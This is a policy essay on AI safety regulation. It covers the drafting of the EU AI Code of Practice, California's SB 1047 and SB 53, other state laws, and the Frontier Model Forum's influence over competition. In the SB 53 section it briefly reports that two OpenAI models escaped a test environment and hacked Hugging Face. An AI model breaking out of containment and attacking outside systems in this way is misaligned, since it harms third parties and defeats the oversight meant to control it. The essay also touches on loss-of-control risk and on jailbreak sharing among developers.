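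The chairs did not mention the complaint in their closing statement. They wrote that the safety chapter involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and that it drew on feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They called it the best framework of its kind in the world.

Providers apparently had even better access at the end. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) stated that leading US companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until that year. According to *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews), several members of the European Parliament later complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament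 about significant late changes.

### Four safety measures, from the first draft to the final text

Better access doesn't prove that companies got what they wanted, so the table follows four measures through the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final Code.

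| Measure | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Independent experts test models, "as appropriate" | Only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | For every systemic risk identified, unless a similarly safe model is already on sale | Mandatory, with exemptions |
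| Risks that every provider must assess | Six | Five | Four | The same four, plus a search for others |
| Serious incidents | Report them and near-misses; no fixed deadline | Reporting near-misses is optional; keep records for 12 months | Report within 2 to 15 days; keep records for 36 months | Report within 2 to 15 days |
| Publication | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Framework, and model reports or similar documents | Only where necessary to assess and reduce risk | Summaries, and only where necessary |

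The requirement for **outside testing** became weaker and then stronger again. After the first draft, providers told the chairs that there were too few qualified testers and that the requirement could become a system of official pre-approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The second draft was close to the providers' position, since it let a company with enough expertise skip outside testing by showing that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market.

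The third draft closed much of that gap. A provider could now claim that its model was similarly safe only if, among other things, the model did not score higher than the older one on any relevant test and had no new abilities. Providers won smaller concessions. They got until November 2025 to find testers and could reject any who would not agree to protect trade secrets.

Companies continued to oppose mandatory outside assessments. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that they contradicted the Act and could expose intellectual property. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that removing the requirement was also discussed, but the final text made the assessments mandatory, with exemptions. These cover models that are similarly safe to existing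 ones and companies that search for a qualified evaluator without finding one (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article). The second exemption could become a loophole if companies don't search very hard.

**The list of risks** shrank as Google and Microsoft had requested. The first draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second merged automated research into loss of control, which shortened the list but removed little. The third moved discrimination and risks to democracy to an optional list of risks for "potential consideration", and dropped election interference from the examples of manipulation.

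The chairs gave a legal reason for removing these risks. The Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most advanced models, and the chairs thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they removed. This is plausible for discrimination, since even a fairly primitive model can discriminate when it sorts job applications. The companies may therefore have got their way because they had the better legal argument. Civil society groups, which had protested that measures to protect fundamental rights should not be voluntary, won a small concession. The final text names only four risks, but CSET notes that it also expects providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

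**Incident reporting** became stricter, with little opposition. The second draft had let companies concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damaged infrastructure, and its examples left out violations of fundamental rights. The chairs removed that passage after objections. They adopted deadlines from another part of the Act, under which a company would have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major security breach and ten for grave physical harm. They also tripled how long companies must keep records, because several participants had found 12 months too short. In their notes, the chairs don't say whether these participants included providers.

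The **publication** requirement became weaker with each draft. Providers called the first draft's demands too burdensome. In response, the second draft let companies publish the model cards they were already producing instead of full reports. The third required publication only where it was necessary for managing risk, and the chairs said this fit the Act more closely. They acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry.

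The final version weakened public transparency further. CSET reads it as requiring companies to publish only summaries, and only for models that could pose more risk than those already on the EU market. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the summaries as a requirement without mentioning these conditions, but CSET quotes the limiting clause. Some of this weakening came after the third draft, when providers reportedly had access to the text that Parliament lacked. Members of Parliament complained partly about late removals of public transparency measures.

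Companies also got the Code's numerical targets removed. The second draft suggested, for example, giving outside researchers access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The industry paper said such targets would distract companies from real safety work, and the third draft contained none.

The comparison could miss some influence because it starts with the first draft. By then the chairs had held a workshop with providers, and they drew on existing best practices and the Seoul commitments. The comparison also leaves out copyright, where companies fought hardest. A member of a non-profit told the campaigners that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". In the third draft, a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about it.

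### Did the Frontier Model Forum take part?

The Partnership on AI says in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that it was among the nearly 1,000 participants who helped develop the Code. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) seems to have made no public submission on it. The FMF's six members had little need for a representative, because they all appear among the companies that the organisers invited to the provider workshops, where they could speak to the chairs directly.

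An industry body could still influence what the Code means in practice. The first two drafts encouraged companies to share the work of evaluating models, possibly with help from "industry organisations". Under the third draft, a method could count as state of the art if industry consensus supported it or if the AI Office confirmed it. The FMF's technical reports set out its members' consensus, so a definition like this would give them some legal weight in Europe, even if nobody from the FMF ever spoke to an official there.

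### Two explanations for the overlap with company practice

The Code resembles what leading companies were already doing. Stelling and colleagues found precedents at several companies for most measures under the third draft's 16 safety commitments. They did not check whether companies complied with the law, and they took no position on whether the measures were good.

One explanation is that the companies set the standard. The Code calls for a safety framework and a report on each model, which several developers had been publishing for a year or more. It also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, and SaferAI had found their frameworks especially vague on that subject. A regulator starting from scratch might have set the limit itself. AI Frontiers gives the example of American aviation, where the regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

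The other explanation is that the drafters took some companies' best practices and made them the benchmark for all. If five of twelve companies follow a practice, the other seven must adopt it once a rule requires it. The leaders may have to change too, because each is good at different things, as SaferAI's grades showed.

AI Frontiers supports this second explanation. When the Code came out, no company's framework thoroughly covered all four risks that the Code makes mandatory. Anthropic's did not cover manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. The Code also calls for estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is, while most companies only compared test scores with a threshold. Henry Papadatos, who wrote the article, had given feedback on the drafts and so had some stake in the result, but CSET also concluded that the safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices".

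The Code kept its requirement for outside testing throughout the drafting, although many developers did no such testing and several objected to the rule. This suggests that companies did not simply write down their existing practices, since a measure that few of them followed would probably have been dropped. The publication rules also differ from existing practice, but they are weaker. A signatory can now publish less than the leading companies already did voluntarily, and less than California has since required of the largest developers.

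### Who signed, and who enforces the Code

By 30 July 2025, all four founders of the FMF (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic) had committed to signing, as had the French developer Mistral, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta refused. Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Commission's list of signatories, as reproduced in part by the website AI for Less Suffering. It therefore has to prove in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

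The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. This gives them a continuing say in what the Code means, which the hundreds of others who took part in drafting it apparently don't have.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office has only been able to enforce them against providers of new models since August 2026. In 2027 its powers will extend to models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It is unclear how much the AI Office has used these powers so far. If it does not enforce the rules, a company that lost an argument over the text could still get what it wanted.

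The chairs also worried about enforcement. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million, but Papadatos doubts that this is enough to deter developers that already spend far more than they earn.

### What the refusals say about industry's influence

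Meta's refusal to sign is weak evidence against the critics' strongest claim, that industry wrote the Code. One of the largest developers would presumably have been willing to sign a code that industry wrote, but Meta announced its decision in February 2025, before the third draft was out, so we can infer little about the final text from it. The industry association CCIA Europe also found the final text too prescriptive, but trade associations have a reason to complain about almost any rule.

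Providers could also use the threat of not signing to weaken the Code, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, because some people in the EU had come to measure its success by whether large companies signed it. A civil society representative similarly told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures.

The Commission published a Code that Meta wouldn't sign, so the drafters evidently didn't give the least willing company whatever it wanted. If five developers would accept rules of strictness 8, 7, 6, 6 and 3 on a scale of 10, doing without the last company's signature would let drafters raise the strictness from 3 to 6 and keep the other four. The drafters may still have given a lot to the companies in the middle. Google cast doubt on its participation early in 2025, then signed after the chairs made discrimination an optional risk, as Google had asked.

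Shortly before the Code appeared, nearly 50 large European companies outside AI development, including Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, asked instead for a two-year pause, according to Dawn. The Commission refused. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. The drafts support his description better than they support either the Commission's denial or the claim that industry wrote the text.

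xAI, which is outside the FMF and reported no outside testing of Grok 4.1, is the most interesting case for the safety floor. By signing the safety chapter it accepted a rule that outsiders must evaluate its riskiest new models, which no industry body had got it to do. Its signature could mean that the chapter is mild enough for a company with a weak safety record, or that the Act left it little choice. The AI Office can find out which by asking xAI who tested its latest model.

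## Do voluntary standards delay binding law or prepare it?

A developer that expects a costly law can save money by voluntarily adopting a milder version of it. Suppose the law would cost 10 and has a 50 percent chance of passing, so its expected cost is 5. The voluntary measure costs 2. If the measure satisfies enough legislators that the law's chance of passing falls to 10 percent, the developer expects to pay 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. That is 2 less than before, so the developer has a financial reason to volunteer even if it doesn't care about safety.

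A voluntary measure may leave the public worse off if it makes a law less likely. Suppose the law would bring 10 units of safety, the measure would bring 3, and adopting the measure cuts the chance of the law from 50% to 10%. Expected safety is 0.5 × 10 = 5 without the measure and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 with it. The measure would have to bring more than about 4.4 units to leave the public better off.

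### When forestalling can benefit everyone

In this example the law becomes less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled why that might happen. Firms first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. If the voluntary cut is large enough, consumers don't organise because a law is no longer worth the effort and expense. Maxwell and colleagues found that, under some conditions, forestalling a law this way benefits both firms and consumers once the costs of influencing policy are included.

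To see how, suppose the law in the example can pass only if people campaign for it, and a campaign costs them the equivalent of 4 units of safety. Without a voluntary measure, they campaign, because they expect 5 units of safety and are left with 1 after costs. If the developer already provides 3 units voluntarily, a campaign raises expected safety from 3 to 6.5, a gain of 3.5, which is less than the campaign costs. People therefore don't campaign and have 3 units instead of 1, while the developer pays 2 instead of an expected 5. Both are better off, although expected safety has fallen from 5 to 3.

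Maxwell and colleagues also found that firms in the United States cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of a law does make companies act voluntarily.

The favourable result depends on people knowing how much safety the voluntary measure provides, and on companies continuing to provide it. Neither is safe to assume for AI, because outsiders can't easily measure how careful a developer is, and four leading developers have weakened their pledges to pause. If the measure in the example shrank from 3 units to half a unit once the campaign had disbanded, people would have done better to campaign. A different model, by de Bettignies and Robinson, gives a less favourable result. In it, companies sometimes lobby for bad rules because they can then profit from being good citizens under them, so corporate responsibility can make society better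 or worse off.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, which uses "preempt" to mean forestall, tested experimentally how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. AI developers have never achieved full participation, since several companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul still haven't published one.

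### How voluntary practice can lead to a law

Voluntary standards can also make a law easier to pass. If several companies publish safety frameworks and stay in business, opponents can't easily argue that requiring such frameworks is unworkable, and legislators have examples to copy. A developer that already pays for a safety measure also has a reason to support a law requiring it of everyone, because the law adds nothing to its costs and it no longer loses business to rivals that skip the measure.

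A law that copies existing practice may be weaker than the law that would otherwise have passed. Suppose the voluntary measure cuts the chance of the strict law, which brings 10 units of safety, to 10 percent. It also creates a 60 percent chance of a mild law that extends the measure to every developer and brings 5 units. In the remaining 30 percent, no law passes and the measure brings 3. Expected safety is then 1 + 3 + 0.9 = 4.9, almost the same as the 5 expected without the measure. Here the voluntary standard both delays a strict law and prepares a mild one. California's experience was similar.

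### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, undergo outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state could have sued a company before any harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, mainly arguing that the federal government should handle risks to national security. It also cited the White House's voluntary commitments, which it said provided "a valuable framework to standardize and formalize safety efforts". This comes close to using voluntary commitments as a reason to wait, though OpenAI didn't claim that they made a law unnecessary. It added that it had endorsed three bills in Congress, which it described as supporting a government testing institute,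 access to research resources, and AI education. None of them would have required a developer to test a model.

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, drew the opposite conclusion from companies' promises. He replied that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", according to *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, and that Meta warned the bill would make California unattractive for AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, arguing that the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts.

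Anthropic (2024) took a position between these in July, offering to support the bill if legislators made many changes. It wanted the law to require each company to publish a safety protocol but let the company decide what the protocol contained. It argued that its own framework, the industry's first, was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous when first applied, so the state might well enforce the wrong practices. It proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol after a catastrophe, instead of the law allowing lawsuits before any harm. Legislators adopted many of the changes. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain.

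Anthropic used voluntary practice as an argument for a milder law rather than for no law. It also admitted that some companies had no framework, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used, and wrote that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not cite companies' commitments as a reason for the veto. He may have had reasons he didn't state, since companies and several members of Congress had lobbied him, but the message doesn't support the claim that voluntary standards led to the veto.

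### SB 53 and the practices it copied

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Anthropic had commented that many of the draft's recommendations already reflected industry practice. SB 53, also by Wiener, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower" than SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

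In the law's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but it gave as a reason to legislate that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by including the information in a system card, the kind of document leading companies were already publishing.

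SB 53 also contains much of what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

| Anthropic's request for SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Companies publish a safety protocol and decide what is in it | Large developers publish a framework on ten set topics and decide what it promises |
| The state acts before harm mainly if a company ignores its protocol or lies about it | Developers must follow their framework and not make misleading statements about it |
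| No new state agency | An existing agency, the Office of Emergency Services, receives reports |
| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Companies may redact the public version and must keep the full one for five years | The same |
| Courts consider the quality of the protocol after a catastrophe | No such provision |

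In 2025, Anthropic got most of the lighter law it had wanted in 2024, without the liability rule it had offered in exchange. This doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and the experts had also recommended transparency.

The missing rule matters because transparency alone, as Anthropic itself told Newsom in August 2024, could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that promises little in its framework still runs little risk of a fine.

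### Which companies supported SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers were already doing, and that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that SB 1047's precise testing requirements would quickly have become outdated. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*.

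OpenAI made the clearest attempt to substitute voluntary agreements for state law. In August 2025, its head of global affairs asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just done both. The Code is backed by a binding law, but a company can end its agreement with CAISI, the federal testing unit, whenever it likes. Under OpenAI's proposal, California would then have had no requirements of its own to enforce.

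California accepted a small part of this idea. Under SB 53, state officials may let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal requirements are at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard breaks California law if it fails to meet it, even if that standard is voluntary everywhere else.

A year later, OpenAI wanted the law to be stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had since added safeguards of its own, which it said caused "great cost and delays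 to frontier research". The incident is enough to explain the request, but a company that has already added such safeguards also has less to lose from a law requiring them.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) hardly appears in this correspondence. Neither OpenAI's two letters nor Anthropic's two from 2024 mention it, so these members did not use the letters to tell California that the FMF's work made a law unnecessary. Anthropic did mention the FMF when endorsing SB 53, as evidence that companies could disclose more about their tests than the bill required. SB 53 may give the FMF some influence over compliance, because large developers must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and the FMF's reports are an obvious source for these.

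SB 53 has done more to protect disclosure than to hold companies to their promises. In December 2025, Anthropic said that under the law, companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" (Wu, 2025, *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*). Two months later, it dropped its commitment to pause and published a long explanation. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

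### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that SB 53 mirrored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks from January 2027 and report critical incidents within 72 hours. New York kept the 72-hour deadline even though Anthropic had called it too short.

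OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed version and asked for a national law. But Leading the Future, the political action committee that OpenAI's president helped fund, had chosen Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, as its first target. A company's stated position on a bill may therefore differ from the political efforts its executives fund.

Illinois legislators can't have copied their audit requirement from common industry practice, because few developers had volunteered for anything like an annual audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. SB 53 only requires companies to explain how they use outside assessors. Six developers made a voluntary promise after Illinois acted, when they signed the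 White House accord on independent audits in September 2026.

Even so, the earlier frameworks probably made the audits easier to legislate. An auditor needs a standard to check a company against, and a published framework provides one, though the standard can be low because the company wrote it.

### Federal preemption

Federal preemption could undo these state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei had publicly opposed the moratorium, while OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws. That December, President Trump ordered his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal framework that would displace state AI laws. Morrison Foerster (2025) reports that many in Congress, including Republicans, had opposed an earlier draft of the order, and that the final version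 limited which state laws the legislation should displace.

Voluntary standards can support preemption in two ways. First, opponents of a new law can argue that existing arrangements are enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, made this argument when it cited developers' voluntary testing with CAISI. Second, Congress can turn industry standards into a federal law that replaces state laws. *Governing AI Without Agencies* favours the second approach, with self-regulation first and a law later where state rules conflict or become excessive.

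A federal law based on current company practice could weaken the rules even if it looked like progress. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish frameworks, which anyone in the world can read, so a federal copy would add little. If that copy overrode state laws, it could end the Illinois audits before they began. Whether such a law raised or lowered standards would depend mainly on which state duties it kept.

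### The June 2026 executive order

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. A White House adviser had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", but Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft over concerns about competition with China, according to Just Security. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that the part creating the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

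Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. In July the administration approved a wider release. It reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

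In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal website Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system. He pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, or whether companies in it could share models with foreign governments. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he argues in full that no single step amounted to licensing, but the treatment of Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the political right.

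"Licensing" describes the effect on the leading companies well, because at least one delayed a release until officials agreed. But a normal licensing law has published criteria and lets a company appeal. Another article on Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress. The informal system avoids that problem as long as companies comply, but it gives them less protection than a statute would.

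A vague voluntary scheme may be worse for a developer than a clear law when the other party is a government that can block its product. This complicates the idea that companies prefer voluntary arrangements because they cost less than a law, and it could help explain why developers have been asking Congress for federal rules.

### Which path each case fits

| Case | Relation to existing company practice | Path |
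|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Built on safety frameworks, but added audits and early lawsuits | Possible forestalling, though the governor gave other reasons |
| SB 53 (2025) | Made frameworks and system cards mandatory | Voluntary practice prepared the law |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Close to SB 53, with faster reporting | Voluntary practice prepared the law |
| SB 315 (2026) | Added annual audits that few companies had volunteered for | Partly prepared, then went further |
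| Federal preemption (pending) | Might turn company practice into federal law | Could set a national minimum or weaken state laws |
| June 2026 order | Extended voluntary testing agreements | Became close to compulsory without a new law |

The state laws are better evidence that voluntary standards prepare binding law than that they delay it, and the text of SB 53 is the strongest evidence. But the laws don't show that the public got the best law available. If SB 1047 had taken effect, California would have had mandatory audits about two years before Illinois will. Critics can reasonably suspect that the companies' frameworks made the milder law look sufficient, but nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed the stricter bill without them. In the opening example, the law's chance falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, but we can't observe either probability in California.

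Comparing states doesn't help to establish whether voluntary standards delay binding law or prepare it, because the same few developers and voluntary commitments were present in all of them. Federal inaction is just as hard to interpret, since Congress may have been too divided to pass a safety law even without those commitments.

The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws have asked leading developers to negotiate a voluntary agreement on the pace of development, verified by outsiders. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that the agreement would not replace state, federal or international action. This case might be easier to judge than earlier ones, because if the companies sign and the same legislators then stop introducing bills, that would be fairly direct evidence that the agreement forestalled binding law.

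## Do standards written by leading firms keep competitors out?

A law that copies the leading developers' practices costs those developers little because they already comply, while a newcomer has to set up the same practices from scratch. Critics therefore suspect that leading companies welcome safety rules partly because the rules would burden smaller rivals more. Economists had described this motive in other industries long before AI developers asked for regulation.

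### Why a firm might want a costly rule

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and that it usually ends up serving them. Control over who may enter the market is one of the most valuable things a government can give an industry. A subsidy attracts new firms, which then share in it, whereas an entry barrier keeps them out. One of Stigler's examples was the American airline regulator, which had not approved any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

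Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as its competitors' costs rise by more. The firm doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, because a rival with higher costs must charge more or sell less, and some of its customers will leave.

Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue and 20 percent for one with $100 million. If the small firm gives up and all its customers move to the large one, which keeps half of the extra revenue as profit, the large firm gains $50 million and pays $20 million. But if three large firms split those customers equally, each gains about $17 million and still pays $20 million, so they lose money unless the rule also removes a second small rival. These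 sums are small for a company with $10 billion in revenue, so a leader would have more reason to worry about a rival that might grow.

Bruce Yandle (1983) explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* why such rules can be popular. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited when the legal shops closed. In the AI version, safety campaigners argue publicly for rules that leading developers profit from.

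A rule that helps bootleggers can still be good, since people may well drink less when the shops are closed. It is more useful to ask whether any part of the rule helps the bootleggers without helping the Baptists' cause. A safety standard with secret entry criteria would be suspicious for that reason, as would one based on tests that rivals may not use.

### Compliance costs next to computing costs

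Thomas, who wants Congress to create a compulsory self-regulator for AI, doesn't expect it to entrench the leading firms much. He argues that compliance costs "are not a meaningful moat" because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. If a newcomer needs $2 billion of computing to train a competitive model, a $20 million compliance bill adds 1 percent, which is unlikely to deter an investor who can provide the $2 billion.

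There are few public figures on what frontier developers spend on compliance, but rough comparisons are possible. Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), and its 2025 revenue comes to about $500,000 per member. If twelve developers equally split the 2010 budget of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, each would pay about $8 million. At Thomas's rate of roughly $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, the $20 million in the example would pay for a testing team of 20. Publishing a safety framework probably takes far fewer people.

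| Yearly cost | Share of $100 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Average FMF fee, about $0.5 million | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| One-twelfth of INPO's budget, about $8 million | 8% | 0.08% |
| Testing team of 20, about $20 million | 20% | 0.2% |

An industry body could remove most of the burden in the first two rows by charging members according to revenue. Testing costs are harder to adjust, because testing a model thoroughly takes about as much work for a small developer as for a large one.

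Thomas's argument holds for companies that train frontier models, but it is weaker for a company that adapts an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download. If the adaptation costs $2 million, a $20 million compliance bill makes the project eleven times as expensive.

Some duties would be a problem for open-weight developers however much they spent on compliance. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it after an accident, but a developer that has released the weights can't see what people do with their copies or take them back. A rule requiring monitoring and withdrawal would therefore favour companies with closed models. It would also address a real danger, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Yandle's Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds, would therefore want this rule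 as much as his bootleggers, who profit from it.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas proposes that American companies running foreign open-weight models should pay for compliance and testing, because the models' developers have no incentive to comply. The companies would also have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that they had not altered a model to weaken its safeguards. To avoid repeated testing, the supervising agency could test models at public expense and keep a register of those it approved. This would probably help a start-up more than any discount on fees, because the start-up could build on an approved model without paying for the basic tests.

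Thomas also expects each developer to want its rivals scrutinised, because different rules are expensive for different firms. He sees this as an advantage because it gives the industry body a reason to enforce its rules. But members may also push for rules mainly because a competitor would struggle to meet them.

### Who can join the Frontier Model Forum and use its work

The Frontier Model Forum's capability requirements for membership are fairly open. The forum says it defined "frontier" more broadly than the state of the art so that more companies could contribute. Most companies that train large models could afford the average fee of half a million dollars a year, even with the three-year commitment.

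The criteria on safety leave more room for judgement, since Amazon and Meta met them without a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page doesn't state who decides on applications, but representatives of the member companies make up the board that oversees the FMF, so the applicant's competitors presumably make the final decision. Flexible criteria let them admit a company that is still improving, but would also let them turn away an unwelcome rival without much explanation.

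There is no sign that standards written by leading firms have kept competitors out. No company seems to have said publicly that the FMF rejected its application. The public record also doesn't show whether xAI, the most prominent American developer outside the FMF, ever applied. Companies that stay out can form their own groups, as Meta and IBM did with the AI Alliance. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* noted that the FMF's four founders were missing from the alliance and suggested that their FMF membership might explain why. Meta later joined the FMF as well.

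Outsiders can use much of the work of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) without joining. Anyone can read its briefs and technical reports. According to the FMF, companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the Virology Capabilities Test, which the AI Safety Fund supported. The fund also paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the FMF planned to release after a review of whether the material was too dangerous to share. Designing such a test is a fixed cost, so sharing it lowers costs for small rivals that can use it for free.

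Information about new attacks is less widely available. Under the March 2025 agreement, FMF members tell each other about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A jailbreak found in one company's model may work on another's, and a non-member may not hear of it until someone has used it. The FMF also proposed dividing the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted networks of experts, and one that companies keep to themselves. A developer outside those networks would have to rediscover some of the results at its own expense.

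Both arrangements have a safety purpose, because a published jailbreak or a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. But withholding the information from a careful non-member makes that developer's product worse without making the public safer. The FMF has said it wants to develop the arrangement to support collaboration beyond its members. Sharing jailbreaks with any developer that can keep them confidential would help competition and raise the minimum level of safety. It would also be an easy way for members to answer the charge of exclusivity.

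Non-members can read the FMF's standards but may find them hard to avoid. California's SB 53 already refers to industry-consensus best practices, and the FMF has asked the US standards agency to build on the FMF's reports. If regulators start treating those reports as the measure of good practice, a company such as Cohere would have to follow standards it had no vote on, or explain why it departed from them.

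### What Cohere, Nvidia and Meta object to

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name" in September 2026. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails and wrote that the dispute is over who writes them. He objected that a few dominant Silicon Valley companies wanted to set the world's safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances.

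Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, designated three rating agencies whose judgements would count under its capital rules. It published no criteria for others to qualify. It approved a few more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three. The agencies charged the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

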